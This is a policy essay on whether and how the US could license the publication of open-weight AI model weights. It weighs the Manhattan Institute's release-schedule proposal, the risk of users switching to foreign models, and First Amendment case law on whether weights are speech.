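The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants more open releases. In its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer note that leading AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant it on the condition that the companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

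The institute argues that Chinese models win customers mainly on price, because any company can host them and competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. American open releases are irregular, so developers cannot plan around them. A release schedule would let them do so. A company that joined would give up some of its freedom to keep weights secret, whereas a licence would limit its freedom to publish them.

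This proposal is more careful than urging companies to publish, because independent evaluators would examine each model first. But the schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, who would find it awkward to fail a model in May if the company had promised to release it by June and customers and politicians were waiting for it. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer could stay out and publish without an evaluation. To contain a dangerous model, the proposal would need to be backed by a licensing requirement or something similar.

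The safe harbour might also help with containment by protecting developers from antitrust law, which makes companies nervous about agreeing with competitors to withhold a product. The leading American developers could then more safely agree not to publish the weights of any model above a certain level of biological capability.

### Would users switch to foreign models?

Opponents of restrictions argue that users would turn to models from China, or to altered copies that nobody monitors. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models are already the global default for open weights, and cites independent tests that found them far easier to trick and hijack than American ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks holding back these competitive models would do more damage to the wider AI ecosystem. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the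 Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could carry out a ban.

The objection is strong against a broad ban. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing ordinary models, a start-up that wanted its own copy of a model would probably download a Chinese one such as Qwen, and the public would be no safer. The objection is much weaker against a licence requirement that covers only models above a high threshold, because the start-up could still choose from many American models below that threshold.

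Users can also switch to a foreign model only if it has the same capability. AISI estimated that open-weight models still trailed closed ones at hacking in mid-2026. If a limit stopped an American developer from publishing a model that matched the best closed ones at hacking, criminals would have to use weaker models for a while. The limit would also delay foreign developers, who could have used the published weights to improve their own models.

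Once a foreign company has published an equally dangerous model, refusing an American licence achieves much less. The agency could therefore approve a release that added little risk. It should still consider the total risk, because small additions accumulate. An American licensing requirement would work best if other governments, particularly China's, had something similar.

### Whether weights are speech

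The main legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that require permission before someone speaks. A licence requirement for publishing model weights could be a prior restraint only if weights are speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether they are, or even whether ordinary software is.

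The best-known cases come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused permission for both the program's source code, which humans can read, and the paper that described it. A trial court held that both were speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that source code can be expressive and rejected the licensing rules. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the case ended without a binding decision.

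Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, won a similar point in 2000. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher conclude that weights probably have no protection. Engineers write and discuss the training software, but they do not explain ideas to each other using billions of numbers. Weights are closer to object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the judges expressed no opinion on it. A note on the revised version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), calls the analysis a starting point for future work.

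The Lawfare essay on SB 1047 reaches the same conclusion because no human writes weights and hardly anyone can interpret them. Henderson and Lemley use much the same fact to argue that weights have no author for copyright purposes. That fact would also weaken a developer's claim to a free-speech right to publish.

Free speech protection does not depend entirely on having an author. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, so users might claim a right to receive a model even if its developer had nothing to say. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and deserve the protection of "pure speech". Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, makes a related case for treating a model's answers as speech. The speech argument is more plausible for answers than for weights, but a court might doubt that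 the government can ban a model because it dislikes the model's answers. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, say the status of weights needs exploring.

### Whether a licence would survive

If weights are speech, what the government must show to defend a law restricting their publication depends on how a court classifies the law. The table follows Mark and Scher, except for the first row, which gives the ordinary test for laws that do not affect speech.

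| How the court sees the law | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | A rational reason for the law |
| The law regulates what a model does, whatever it expresses | A substantial link to an important public interest |
| The law targets what a model says | A compelling interest, and rules narrowly tailored to it |
| The government bans a particular publication outright | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

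The government once met something like the last test. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a trial judge in Wisconsin forbade it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, which made the order pointless. The case is a weak precedent because no higher court reviewed the order. It also shows that a restraint on one publisher stops being effective once another publishes similar information.

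A licence aimed at what the weights do would have a better chance in court. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program for copying DVDs, was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it. The order rested on a federal statute that bans tools for getting around copy protection. Unlike the film industry's trade-secret claim in California, the statute did not depend on secrecy. Mark and Scher add that courts have also upheld restrictions on software for making untraceable guns.

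The same reasoning applies to a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. It applies less well to a test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, which looks more like a rule about content and would require the government to show a compelling interest. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid an American group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered only help given in coordination with the terrorists, and a company that publishes weights to the public is not coordinating with anyone.

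Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not courts eventually call them speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required of other licences:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

A published capability threshold would satisfy the first safeguard better than the "unreasonable risk" standard in the ban New York removed from its RAISE Act. The Senate draft includes court review. By contrast, the federal review of closed models would meet few of these safeguards. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear even which models the unpublished rules cover.

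The last safeguard, which requires the government to justify a refusal, is the hardest to combine with containment. Mark and Scher accept it, but they also want the developer to demonstrate that its model is safe, as a drug company does. When the evidence is uncertain, requiring the developer to show safety keeps the weights secret, while requiring the government to justify a refusal lets the developer publish them. A workable law could require the developer to supply the test results and the agency to persuade a judge that they show a serious danger. Courts have allowed censors to hold a film briefly while a judge decides, and the reason for holding weights is stronger because a judge can no longer keep them from anyone after they are uploaded.
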